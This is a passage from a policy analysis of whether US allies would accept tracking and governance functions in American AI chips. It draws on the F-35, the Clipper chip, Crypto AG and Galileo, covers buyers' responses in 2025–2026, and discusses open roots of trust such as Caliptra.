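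Other partners objected that the F-35's ALIS system sent the United States information they regarded as their own. Two of them threatened to leave the programme, according to US Defense Department documents described in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019). Several countries have since worked on firewalls to protect their data, which TWZ says help at least to a degree. Allies were therefore willing to stay in a system that sent their data to the United States once they had some control over what it sent.

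### Which F-35 buyers left?

American control through software probably had less to do with the second thoughts of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland than CSIS suggests.

Switzerland decided to cut its F-35 order from 36 aircraft to about 30 because the price had risen, according to Breaking Defense's *Swiss cutting F-35 order by six* (2026). The United States had abandoned what the Swiss understood to be a fixed price, adding an estimated 650 million to 1.3 billion Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council said it was still committed to the aircraft, although surveys in March and April 2025 found that about 81% of respondents viewed the purchase negatively, as Defence Industry Europe's *Poll shows majority of Swiss oppose purchase of F-35A Lightning II* reports.

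Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 and chose European aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS* (2025). However, more than a year before the kill switch dispute, Spain's defence ministry had told Janes (2023) that it knew of no interest in any aircraft but the Eurofighter. Portugal had not committed to buying the F-35 when its officials expressed doubts.

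Canada is the best example of a buyer whose trust fell. Prime Minister Mark Carney put its full order of 88 F-35s under review during the trade war with the United States. The review was still under way on 29 October 2026, although Canada had received its first two jets, committed money to at least 16 and ordered spare parts, according to *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*, a 2026 report by The Canadian Press. The Swedish company Saab is offering to build its Gripen E in Canada. The Gripen E has an American engine, so buying it would reduce Canada's dependence on Washington but not end it.

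Germany's defence minister confirmed the country's F-35 order in March 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Spain rejects Lockheed Martin F-35 in favour of Eurofighter and FCAS*. Germany wants the F-35 largely because the jet can carry the American nuclear bombs that NATO allies share.

That same month Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, publicly regretted helping to choose the F-35, fearing that Washington might use it as leverage over Greenland. In October Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more, on top of its original 27. The Danish Ministry of Defence presented the purchase as a historic strengthening of its forces. Reuters' *Denmark to Boost Arctic Defense by $4.26 billion, Buy 16 New F-35s* (2025) says that Denmark was trying to fend off American criticism of Greenland's defences. If so, the country with perhaps the most reason to fear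 American leverage bought more American aircraft partly because of American pressure, and the order alone doesn't show that Denmark was satisfied with its supplier.

The United States and its partners expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying the same type of Russian missile that India had ordered. Turkey had already paid for aircraft that it never received, and its companies lost their work making parts. Turkey is now developing its own stealth fighter.

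In October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that their terminals for Starshield, a military version of SpaceX's Starlink, no longer worked above about 160 km/h. The limit disrupted their fast drones. Marinero's *The F-35's Software Dependencies* reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the US government owned Starshield and decided any limits on speed. Reports disagreed about who had ordered the change. Ukraine has no alliance treaty with Washington, but allied defence ministries now have a recent example of someone in America restricting working equipment during a war. Denials that the F-35 has a kill switch don't address that worry, because Starshield's operator could restrict the terminals by changing their settings, without a hidden kill switch.

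### The Clipper chip and the Pentium III

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The US government would split each chip's unique key between two of its agencies, the Treasury and the national standards institute. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt a call. The National Security Agency kept the encryption method secret, so a buyer could not examine it properly.

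The plan offered foreigners very little. A French company that bought a Clipper phone would have protected its calls from everyone except the US government, which held the keys under American law. According to CSIS, European and Asian firms sold alternatives by appealing to privacy and sovereignty, and American technology companies lost business. But American export rules at the time also limited most foreign customers to weak encryption, so foreign firms would have had a selling point even without Clipper.

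The US government then tried to persuade other governments to adopt similar systems. In March 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published guidelines on cryptography that allowed national rules on government access but didn't recommend the American approach. Allied governments objected mainly to giving the Americans access, not to government access in principle. They wanted access for their own police. France restricted encryption heavily in the 1990s, and Britain considered a system in which licensed companies would hold the keys.

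The Pentium III dispute began with a much weaker mechanism, a unique serial number that software could read. Intel announced in January 1999 that each of these processors would carry one, 96 bits long. The number could not be used to stop the computer or locate it. Intel suggested it would help companies identify customers and manage their machines. Privacy groups called for a boycott because they thought websites would use it to track people.

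Intel responded within days by offering software to switch the serial number off. The next month *c't*, a German computer magazine, showed that another program could switch it back on without the user's knowledge. Later that year, advisers to the European Parliament asked its members to consider legal measures to keep such chips out of European computers. Intel left the number out of its next generation of processors.

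People rejected the Pentium III's serial number but kept buying the chip throughout the dispute, and Intel could drop the number without losing anything important. Nvidia could not drop its chips' private keys as easily, because the chips need them for confidential computing, which many customers want. The key in an H100 identifies the chip far more securely than Intel's number did, yet it has provoked no comparable boycott. Buyers may therefore tolerate an identity in a chip when it is useful to them. The Pentium case also shows the risk of relying on an off switch to reassure buyers, since a demonstration by a single magazine discredited Intel's claim that users could turn the number off.

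### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments over several decades. Its customers trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies arranged for the machines to use weakened encryption that they could break. The reports drew on the agencies' own internal histories.

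The customers set their own keys, which gave them a false sense of control because the weakness was in the encryption method. Several were NATO members, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Germans left the partnership in 1993, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

Some customers became suspicious. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. Several other countries then suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Governments with their own codebreakers therefore either could not prove the machines were weak or would not pay to replace them.

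The weakened Swiss machines are the best evidence that an ally's fear of hidden functions is reasonable. They also weaken the idea that allies could avoid this risk by buying from a neutral country. A foreign intelligence service might also control a Swiss or Israeli supplier of AI chips, and buyers would have just as much trouble finding out. In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the weakened machines since 1993.

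Crypto AG's buyers willingly used its encryption machines for decades without knowing about the weaknesses that let US and West German intelligence read their messages. Long use of a chip is therefore evidence of consent to a built-in mechanism only if the buyer knows the mechanism is there.

### Galileo

Until May 2000, the United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Civilian position readings could be off by as much as 100 metres. Washington could also deny the signal within a region during a war. Civilian GPS has no user keys, so a French airline could not buy an exemption.

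In February 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system, and warned about depending on satellites that another country's military controlled. The United States tried to stop the project, and in December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's signals could interfere with American military operations. The same month, President Jacques Chirac of France said that Europe risked becoming a vassal without its own system. European governments approved Galileo in March 2002.

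Washington had already removed the most obvious grievance by ending the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals, but the Europeans still went ahead with Galileo. They were responding to Washington's ability to degrade the signal, not only to its past use of that ability. This is a reason to doubt that a promise of restraint would keep allies from looking for other chips.

The United States and Europe reached an agreement in June 2004. Europe changed the design of Galileo's open signal so that each side could jam the other's civilian signals in a war zone without blocking its own military ones. Three years later the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the equipment to add deliberate errors. European pressure may have contributed to that decision, though the errors had also lost much of their military value.

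Galileo began offering services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal. By 2020 it had cost roughly €10 billion, shared among more than two dozen countries. Allies never stopped using GPS, and most phones now combine signals from both systems. The EU controls access to Galileo's encrypted service for governments. After Britain voted to leave the EU, it lost its place in the secure parts of the system, which it had helped to build.

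### What separates the two groups

| Case | Who held the keys | What the supplier could see or stop | What the buyer could check | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military GPS modules | United States | Withdraw the encrypted signal | Performance | Civilian GPS, later Galileo | Accepted |
| COMCASA | United States | Promised not to cut off equipment or share data | Terms, but with little power to enforce them | Indian systems | Accepted after years of refusal |
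| Weapons inspection | No keys involved | See numbers and storage | What inspectors did on site | Other countries' weapons | Accepted |
| F-35 | United States and Lockheed | See maintenance data; stop parts and updates | Very little, except for Israel | Less stealthy aircraft | Mostly accepted |
| Clipper chip | Two US agencies | Decrypt calls | Little, as the method was secret | Other encryption | Refused |
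| Pentium III serial number | No secret key | Let software identify the computer | Whether the number was switched off | Other processors | Chip accepted, feature dropped |
| Crypto AG | Buyers, using a weakened method | Read messages | Not the weakness | Own machines | Accepted in ignorance, then trust lost |
| Civilian GPS | No user keys | Degrade or deny the signal | Accuracy | None before Galileo | Used while Europe built a rival |

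Neither foreign control of the keys nor the buyer's ability to check the product explains which products allies refused. The United States controlled the keys for both military GPS, which allies accepted, and the Clipper chip, which they refused. Most F-35 buyers could check almost nothing about the aircraft and bought it anyway.

The availability of alternatives explains much more. A company that disliked Clipper could buy another encrypted phone, and Intel could remove the serial number without harming the chip, but an air force that wanted a stealth fighter had to buy the F-35. Justin Bronk, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, wrote that a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment, according to TWZ. An AI developer who wants the best chips is in a position much more like the air force's than like that of a company buying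 phones in 1993.

The purpose of the control also mattered. American keys keep enemies from faking the military GPS signal, which protects allied soldiers as much as American ones. Clipper's key arrangement mainly served the US government. A location check on an AI chip looks more like Clipper, since its main benefit to a German university is indirect. Attestation looks more like the GPS module, because the buyer's customers can use it to protect their data.

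These two explanations are hard to separate because there are so few cases and the accepted products were mostly military, hard to replace and useful to the buyer. But together the explanations suggest that allies would accept reporting chips for as long as American chips were clearly better, and that many would fund a substitute in the meantime, as they did with Galileo.

Allies also treated reporting differently from shutdown. They accepted yearly counts, visits by inspectors and much maintenance data. No ally in these cases knowingly bought equipment with a declared off switch. The closest equivalent was losing keys or support, but a GPS receiver without keys still works in civilian mode, and an F-35 without support can still fly for a while. When India suspected that Washington might turn its radios off, it did not agree to terms until it was promised that this would not happen.

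### Where AI chips are different

Military equipment is supplied within an alliance, which gives the supplier its own reason to keep the equipment working. If Russia attacked Norway, the United States would probably want Norwegian F-35s in the air, because its own pilots would be fighting beside them. That shared interest protects Norway better than any contract does. The United States has no similar reason to keep a cloud company in Oslo running, and the company may even compete with American ones.

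The alliance also limits how much independence a buyer gains by refusing one American product. The Swiss defence ministry points out that European fighters also use GPS and an American data link. Bronk similarly says that for allies who rely on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions, the F-35's software "isn't your main problem". A defence ministry in that position might think one more dependence hardly matters, but a hospital or a bank doesn't have that reason to be relaxed about it.

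Allies have some influence over the F-35 because they help make it. BAE Systems, a British company, earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023, according to a former Royal Air Force officer quoted by TWZ. American squadrons also need F-35 parts made in European plants. A few countries have similar influence over AI chips through ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, but a buyer such as Portugal or Malaysia has very little.

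Civilian data centres also involve people who had no part in the agreement between governments. When India signed COMCASA, its government accepted the risk only for its own aircraft. A German cloud company may have thousands of customers, including law firms and foreign companies, and data protection law gives many people a say in how it handles their information. Customers who disliked a reporting chip could move their work to another provider without waiting for their government to act. Most other providers also use Nvidia's chips, so customers could switch most easily for AI work that older or less powerful chips can handle.

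AI chips are also far more numerous than F-35s. Lockheed had built just over 990 F-35s by March 2024, and officials can know where each one is based. Nvidia's tracking software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Governments can negotiate national exceptions and send a team to install each upgrade when there are a few dozen aircraft. Exceptions for hundreds of thousands of chips would have to be written into the firmware and contracts that every buyer receives.

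## How buyers of AI chips have responded since 2025

Since January 2025, friendly governments have complained loudly about getting too few American AI chips and much less about the conditions attached to them. This seems closer to how buyers responded to the F-35 than to the Clipper chip, as expected while Nvidia has so few competitors. Evidence of how buyers respond to tracking itself covers a very short period, because Nvidia did not make it compulsory for a large group of foreign customers until 30 November 2026.

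### The 2025 country tiers

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, including the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Fourteen of those 17, including Poland and Portugal, also belong to NATO.

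Under the rule, a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A company that met American security and reporting standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years, and a government that signed an arrangement with Washington could double its country's limit. The official announcement, reposted by The FPS Review, said the rule would give allies and partners clarity about how they could benefit from AI. Unlike the Chip Security Act, the rule at least offered a stated number of chips in return for accepting conditions.

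The European Commission objected the same day. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits because it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". In their statement, they objected to the restricted access but not to the security standards. Poland's digital affairs minister also protested.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Nvidia had lobbied hard, so it is difficult to tell how much the Europeans influenced the decision. The tiers remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed them in November 2026.

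The episode shows that European governments can object within hours when an American chip policy hurts them. It is weak evidence of how they would react to chip tracking, because the 50,000-chip limit directly threatened their supply. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in September 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so two such machines would have used nearly all of Poland's allowance.

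### Europe's promise to buy

Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) suggested that Trump might use export licences to bargain with "second-tier" countries in trade talks. Chips later became part of trade talks, but with the EU as a whole.

In a joint trade statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to stop technology leaking to destinations of concern. The United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

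The $40 billion commitment would buy about 1.3 million chips at an assumed $30,000 each, or 13 times as many as Nvidia's tracking software covers today. But the commitment is not binding, and private companies and national governments would have to buy most of the chips.

The statement doesn't mention location verification. If Congress made it a general requirement, American negotiators could argue that the EU had already agreed in principle to match it. European negotiators could reply that they had agreed to work on rules against leakage, which their own customs officers could enforce. The EU also signed under threat of higher tariffs, so the statement is better evidence of what the EU would tolerate than of what it wanted.

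### The Gulf deals

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted more demanding terms. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. News reports described a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

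The first large approvals for the Gulf states' own companies took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". This was about a third of G42's yearly share under the reported plan. Commerce did not publish the full conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the reporting must come from the chips themselves.

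These deals are the best evidence that some buyers will accept close monitoring in exchange for chips. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its data centres, which meant giving up its most obvious alternative supplier. A buyer that planned to comply only until it could get chips elsewhere would have wanted to keep that option.

But the Gulf states are unusual. They had billions of dollars to invest in America, no chip industry to protect, and ties to China that the US government wanted them to cut. A German ministry already has access to the chips, so it would get much less in return for the same promises.

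### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory

Nvidia's tracking software was originally voluntary. Nvidia called it "opt-in" in a December 2025 headline, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes how the company presented it to large cloud companies as a way to manage their machines. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026). By 6 November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to sign up for it to be official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "non-US Neocloud providers".

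Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia announced no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse. Nvidia also didn't say whether the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive data outside its audits.

Nvidia did not define "neocloud" either. The term clearly covers Nscale, a British company that agreed in October 2025 to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia chips in Europe and the United States. That is twice as many chips as Fleet Intelligence covers now. It is less clear whether it covers Deutsche Telekom, which rents out AI chips in Munich but is mainly a telephone company. Universities, ministries and companies that run their own chips appear to be exempt for now.

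As worded, the requirement also seems to depend on the provider's nationality rather than the chips' location. CoreWeave, an American neocloud with data centres in Britain and Scandinavia, would apparently be exempt, while Nscale would not. The Chip Security Act amendment and the November export rule both favour American-owned operators in a similar way, so even European companies with nothing to hide have a fair commercial complaint.

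### The November rule behind it

Two weeks before Nvidia's announcement, the US government had imposed a licence requirement on chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, closing a gap that location checks can't close. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers companies headquartered in Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, but exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

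The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Blackwell-generation B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together. A fairly small neocloud could therefore reach it with one large Chinese customer. Operators already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

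Enforcing this rule requires knowing who is renting the chips, and Nvidia may already be collecting that information. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia their customers' names and computing needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published such a requirement. If the report is right, neoclouds that want new chips are already giving Nvidia information much more sensitive than the chips' location.

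The bureau also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. A host state therefore has reasons to cooperate whether or not it likes the rule.

### How Malaysia and Singapore reacted

Malaysia changed its position on the Singapore-based company Megaspeed within three weeks. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a local unit of Megaspeed, and could not see which law the unit might have broken, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The United States then put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist. By 1 December, Malaysia had ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do any business with the seven companies,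 including hosting them or renting them capacity, as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports.

Malaysia's government was also considering its own law on data centres. Applicants would have to disclose who operated each site, where it was and how many GPUs it would bring in. The US Commerce Department could collect almost the same facts under the Chip Security Act. Malaysia evidently doesn't object to such a register but wants to keep one itself, which fits the view that host states would accept mechanisms they share control of.

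Malaysia has also set limits. In parliament on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips US companies make in Malaysia may be exported only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Anwar was talking about manufacturing, not tracking, but his statement is an unusually frank description of dependence.

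Singapore has come closest to an official position on verification. After the new export rule came out, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies use AI chips there, according to Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. In return, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking "trusted access" to chips for honest companies, according to Ng (2026) in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Wong's offer would probably cover inspections and shared records, but it doesn't commit Singapore to accepting any function inside a chip.

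Singapore is a close American partner but not a treaty ally. As of 5 December 2026, five days after Nvidia's announcement, no treaty ally appears to have stated an official position on chip tracking. Allies may not mind it, or they may have had too little time to respond. They may also see the requirement as a private company's sales terms, or prefer not to criticise Congress while it is still settling the wording of the Chip Security Act. Foreign governments and companies can comment on the November export rule until 19 January 2027, when the public comment period closes.

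### What operators have said

Operators have said little in public. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. The company is based in Illinois and has a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supports safeguards against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance.

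This is the same bargain that supporters of the Chip Security Act describe, and the company would clearly accept it. But a reseller that needs approvals to make sales has very different interests from a government protecting its secrets.

No European neocloud appears to have refused or publicly criticised the requirement. But a European operator that has promised its customers to keep all data about its service in Europe would need to check whether that promise covers the readings sent to Nvidia's servers.

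### China's response

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

In August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the three months to April, but only about $50 million in the three months to October. Huang said in October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

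Fear of backdoors was probably not the main cause. Washington had itself blocked H20 sales from April to July, and Beijing had wanted for years to move its companies to Chinese chips. The accusation gave Beijing a good public reason for the move. Still, a proposal in Congress was enough to make the accusation plausible, even though Nvidia had declared no tracking function in the H20. Other governments that want to favour domestic suppliers could use a real mechanism to justify doing so.

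Even China did not give up American chips completely. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, The American Bazaar reports. The next month, Beijing approved purchases of about 400,000 H200s by three of China's largest technology companies, according to Reuters. Chinese customers also continued to buy smuggled chips. Chinese companies still wanted the better American chips, even though China has the strongest reasons of any buyer to distrust them and the most developed alternative.

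### What else could an ally buy?

American alternatives to Nvidia, such as AMD's chips, would not help a buyer that objects to American control, because the US government could impose the same conditions on those chips. The other options are small, at an early stage, or politically difficult.

| Chip or project | Maker | Main use | Date and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhea1 | SiPearl, France | General computing in supercomputers | Design finished in July 2025 |
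| Europa | Axelera, Netherlands | Running AI models, mostly outside large data centres | Announced in October 2025 for delivery in 2026 |
| DARE | EU research project | Three chips, one of them for AI | €240 million for three years from March 2025 |
| RNGD | FuriosaAI, South Korea | Running AI models in data centres | First batch of about 4,000 in January 2026 |
| Ascend | Huawei, China | Training and running AI models | At most 200,000 in 2025, by an American official's estimate |

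None of the European or South Korean chips in the table can replace Nvidia's best chips for training the largest models. The French start-up VSORA is designing a more powerful data-centre chip, but the $46 million it raised for this in April 2025 is less than a tenth of the cost of designing a leading AI chip.

Allied governments are spending far more on American chips than on replacing them. The first phase of DARE will cost less than 1% of the $40 billion the EU said it intended to spend on American chips. In October 2025 South Korea's government and largest companies announced plans to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, about 65 times FuriosaAI's first batch. Japan's current national supercomputer, Fugaku, runs entirely on processors designed by Fujitsu, but its successor, planned for around 2030, will also use Nvidia GPUs.

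If willingness to fund a substitute is a good test of acceptance, the allies seem fairly comfortable with American chips. But they made most of these decisions before tracking was compulsory for anyone, and Europe's spending on Galileo, its alternative to GPS, also started small.

Huawei has the most capable alternative but exports very little of it. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day or so. Two months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small quantities to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed any deals. Huawei has trouble making enough chips for China, and the US government has warned that companies using Ascend chips may violate American export controls.

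The United States could restrict a European chip too if it were made with American technology, and the November rule keeps that power, as Morrison Foerster notes. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that need licences, such as Malaysia and Singapore, to have advanced chips made abroad. The countries with the most reason to resent the new rules will therefore find it harder to avoid them by designing their own chips.

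### European sovereignty rules

Most European rules on "sovereign" cloud services deal with who owns the service, whose law applies to it and where the data is stored, so they may not exclude foreign chips that report to their maker.

France's certificate for sensitive cloud services, SecNumCloud, limits non-European ownership of the provider and requires protection from non-European law, but it does not require European chips. In December 2025 the certificate went to S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence firm Thales that runs its service on Google's software. Deutsche Telekom advertises its Munich data centre as sovereign, although the centre uses up to 10,000 Nvidia chips.

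In October 2025, the European Commission published a scoring system for a €180 million purchase of cloud services. It gave bidders a sovereignty level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. The supply chain objective, which included the origin of hardware and firmware, had the largest weight, at 20% of the total score. The top level allows no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU, so a provider that relied on Nvidia presumably could not reach it. Such a provider could still win at a lower level if it met the contract's minimum.

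Tracking may cause more trouble under these rules than the chips' origin does. A European operator can buy an American chip and still claim full control over its data centre, but that claim is harder to make if the operator must also run software that reports to the chip's maker and helps American officials with audits. If a European regulator challenges Fleet Intelligence, it will probably ask what data leaves the data centre and who can demand it. Nvidia could address much of this concern by keeping the reports on servers in Europe, though an American company would still control them.

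### How soon could an ally leave?

An ally could now start running trained AI models of moderate size on chips from suppliers other than Nvidia. South Korean chips are on sale in the thousands, and European ones may follow within a year or two. A ministry with a few hundred staff using an AI assistant could put its most sensitive work on a small cluster of these chips and wouldn't need 50,000 of Nvidia's best.

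Replacing Nvidia in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips for training large models would take much longer, because a new chip needs years of design work, manufacturing capacity at TSMC and software that programmers are willing to use. AI tools can now do much of the programming, which should weaken one of Nvidia's main advantages, but they cannot speed up the addition of production lines at TSMC nearly as much. If a group of European or Asian governments committed several billion dollars in early 2027, they might have a competitive chip in large numbers between 2031 and 2034. At current spending levels, they probably would not have one by then.

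A chip that Washington could not restrict at all would also need design software and factory equipment made without American technology. China has been working towards this for years with far more money than any single ally has offered, and it still wants Nvidia's chips. An ally unhappy with tracking in 2027 would therefore probably buy at least one more generation of American chips for its largest clusters, and perhaps two.

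## Can the supplier bind itself?

An ally that keeps buying American chips into the early 2030s will depend on the supplier's promises about how it will use their built-in governance functions. Nvidia can promise to check only a chip's location, but it could later break that promise with a firmware update, perhaps on orders from the US government. The promise becomes believable if breaking it would require someone else's consent, or if the buyer would notice a breach in time to respond.

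The supplier has reason to distrust the buyer too. A German university may worry that Nvidia will add an off switch, while Nvidia and the US government worry that a company posing as a university will send the chips to Shenzhen. If owners could rewrite the firmware, the university would feel safer, but a smuggler could delete the location check. If Nvidia sealed the chip so that owners could not examine or alter it, the check would be harder to remove, but the university's engineers could not look for an off switch.

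Nuclear arms control has the same problem, because an inspector and a host must both trust the instrument that measures a warhead. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) divides the problem into two tasks. The host must make sure the instrument won't leak secrets, and the inspector must make sure its readings are genuine. Either task is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. MacArthur and colleagues expect reciprocity to restrain both sides, since the host of one visit will be the inspector on the next. A buyer of AI chips has no such protection as long as chips in American data centres are exempt from the checks.

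### Open designs

A buyer would gain most from an open design in the root of trust, because that part controls which firmware the chip will run. Two open roots of trust are now in use or close to it.

OpenTitan is a small security chip that Google and its partners spent seven years developing. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing it were on sale, with chips made by Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company. lowRISC expected it to reach Google's data centres later in the year (*OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*). Before that, Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked the finished chips in its laboratory. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. This is good evidence that an allied institute can examine an open design thoroughly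 and get its makers to improve it. But OpenTitan in this form is a separate chip, so it can't reveal what happens inside a GPU.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chipmakers build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and CHIPS Alliance (2022), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, took it on to publish the circuit's source code, tests and firmware. When a chip starts, Caliptra measures the code and settings that the rest of the chip loads, and signs a report of them. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, lists data-centre GPUs as an intended use, and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes growing adoption by cloud companies. Nvidia's role as a founder doesn't show that any particular Nvidia AI chip contains Caliptra.

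Several things stay closed even in a chip that uses Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance leaves the factory's own circuit blocks, the analogue parts, the physical protections and the testing after manufacture to each chipmaker. The specification also doesn't cover how the factory protects the secret from which each chip derives its identity. The biggest gap for a buyer is the supplier's proprietary firmware on the rest of the GPU. Caliptra could confirm which version of that firmware a chip was running, but not what the firmware does.

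Published source code helps only if the buyer can show that the chip runs it. A ministry could compile the root of trust's firmware and compare its hash with the one in the chip's signed report. Britain struggled to reproduce Huawei's builds, but a root of trust has far less code. The ministry would still rely on the chip's own report, so it would also want images of the root of trust, a small part of the silicon, to confirm that the circuit matches the published design.

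Caliptra gives the owner some control as well. The specification describes a dual signature, in which the manufacturer vouches for the firmware and the owner authorises it, so the owner can refuse an update. But slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip design conference, describe "vendor authored firmware only", so the owner can't write one. If Nvidia stopped fixing security flaws, a German owner could not issue its own firmware fixes.

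The owner's veto could also protect someone who buys smuggled chips. CHIPS Alliance wants second-hand chips to pass to a new owner without carrying the previous owner's identity. This is sensible for an honest resale, but it might let a smuggler's customer become the recognised owner and refuse every update that Washington wanted. An export control official would therefore probably want a third party involved.

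Foreign governments also have little say in the design. Anyone may contribute to Caliptra, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. All four are American. A European government that disliked a change could use an older version in its own chip, but it could not put that version into Nvidia's chips.

### A verifier that answers only yes or no

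The buyer can limit what the supplier learns by hosting the verifier, the server that checks the chips, in its own country. Germany, for example, could host the server for chips in Germany and have German staff run it. The server would receive the chips' replies, network addresses and firmware versions, but report to the Commerce Department only whether the chips passed.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the other side chooses the questions. If Commerce could ask whether a centre had used more than a certain amount of computing, and change the amount each time, it could halve the range of possible totals with every answer. Twenty answers would narrow the range by a factor of about a million (2²⁰). So the two governments would have to agree on the question and how often to ask it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests physically limiting how much data a monitoring device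 can send, and keeping such devices off the internet where possible. These measures would also make it hard for the verifying side to sabotage many devices with a single message.

Commerce would worry about the opposite, that a verifier under German control might show chips as present when they were missing. Britain and Norway spent years on a similar problem. In 2007 they began to design an "information barrier", an instrument that would let an inspector confirm what was in a sealed warhead container without learning how the warhead was made. This was the first collaboration in this field between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them.

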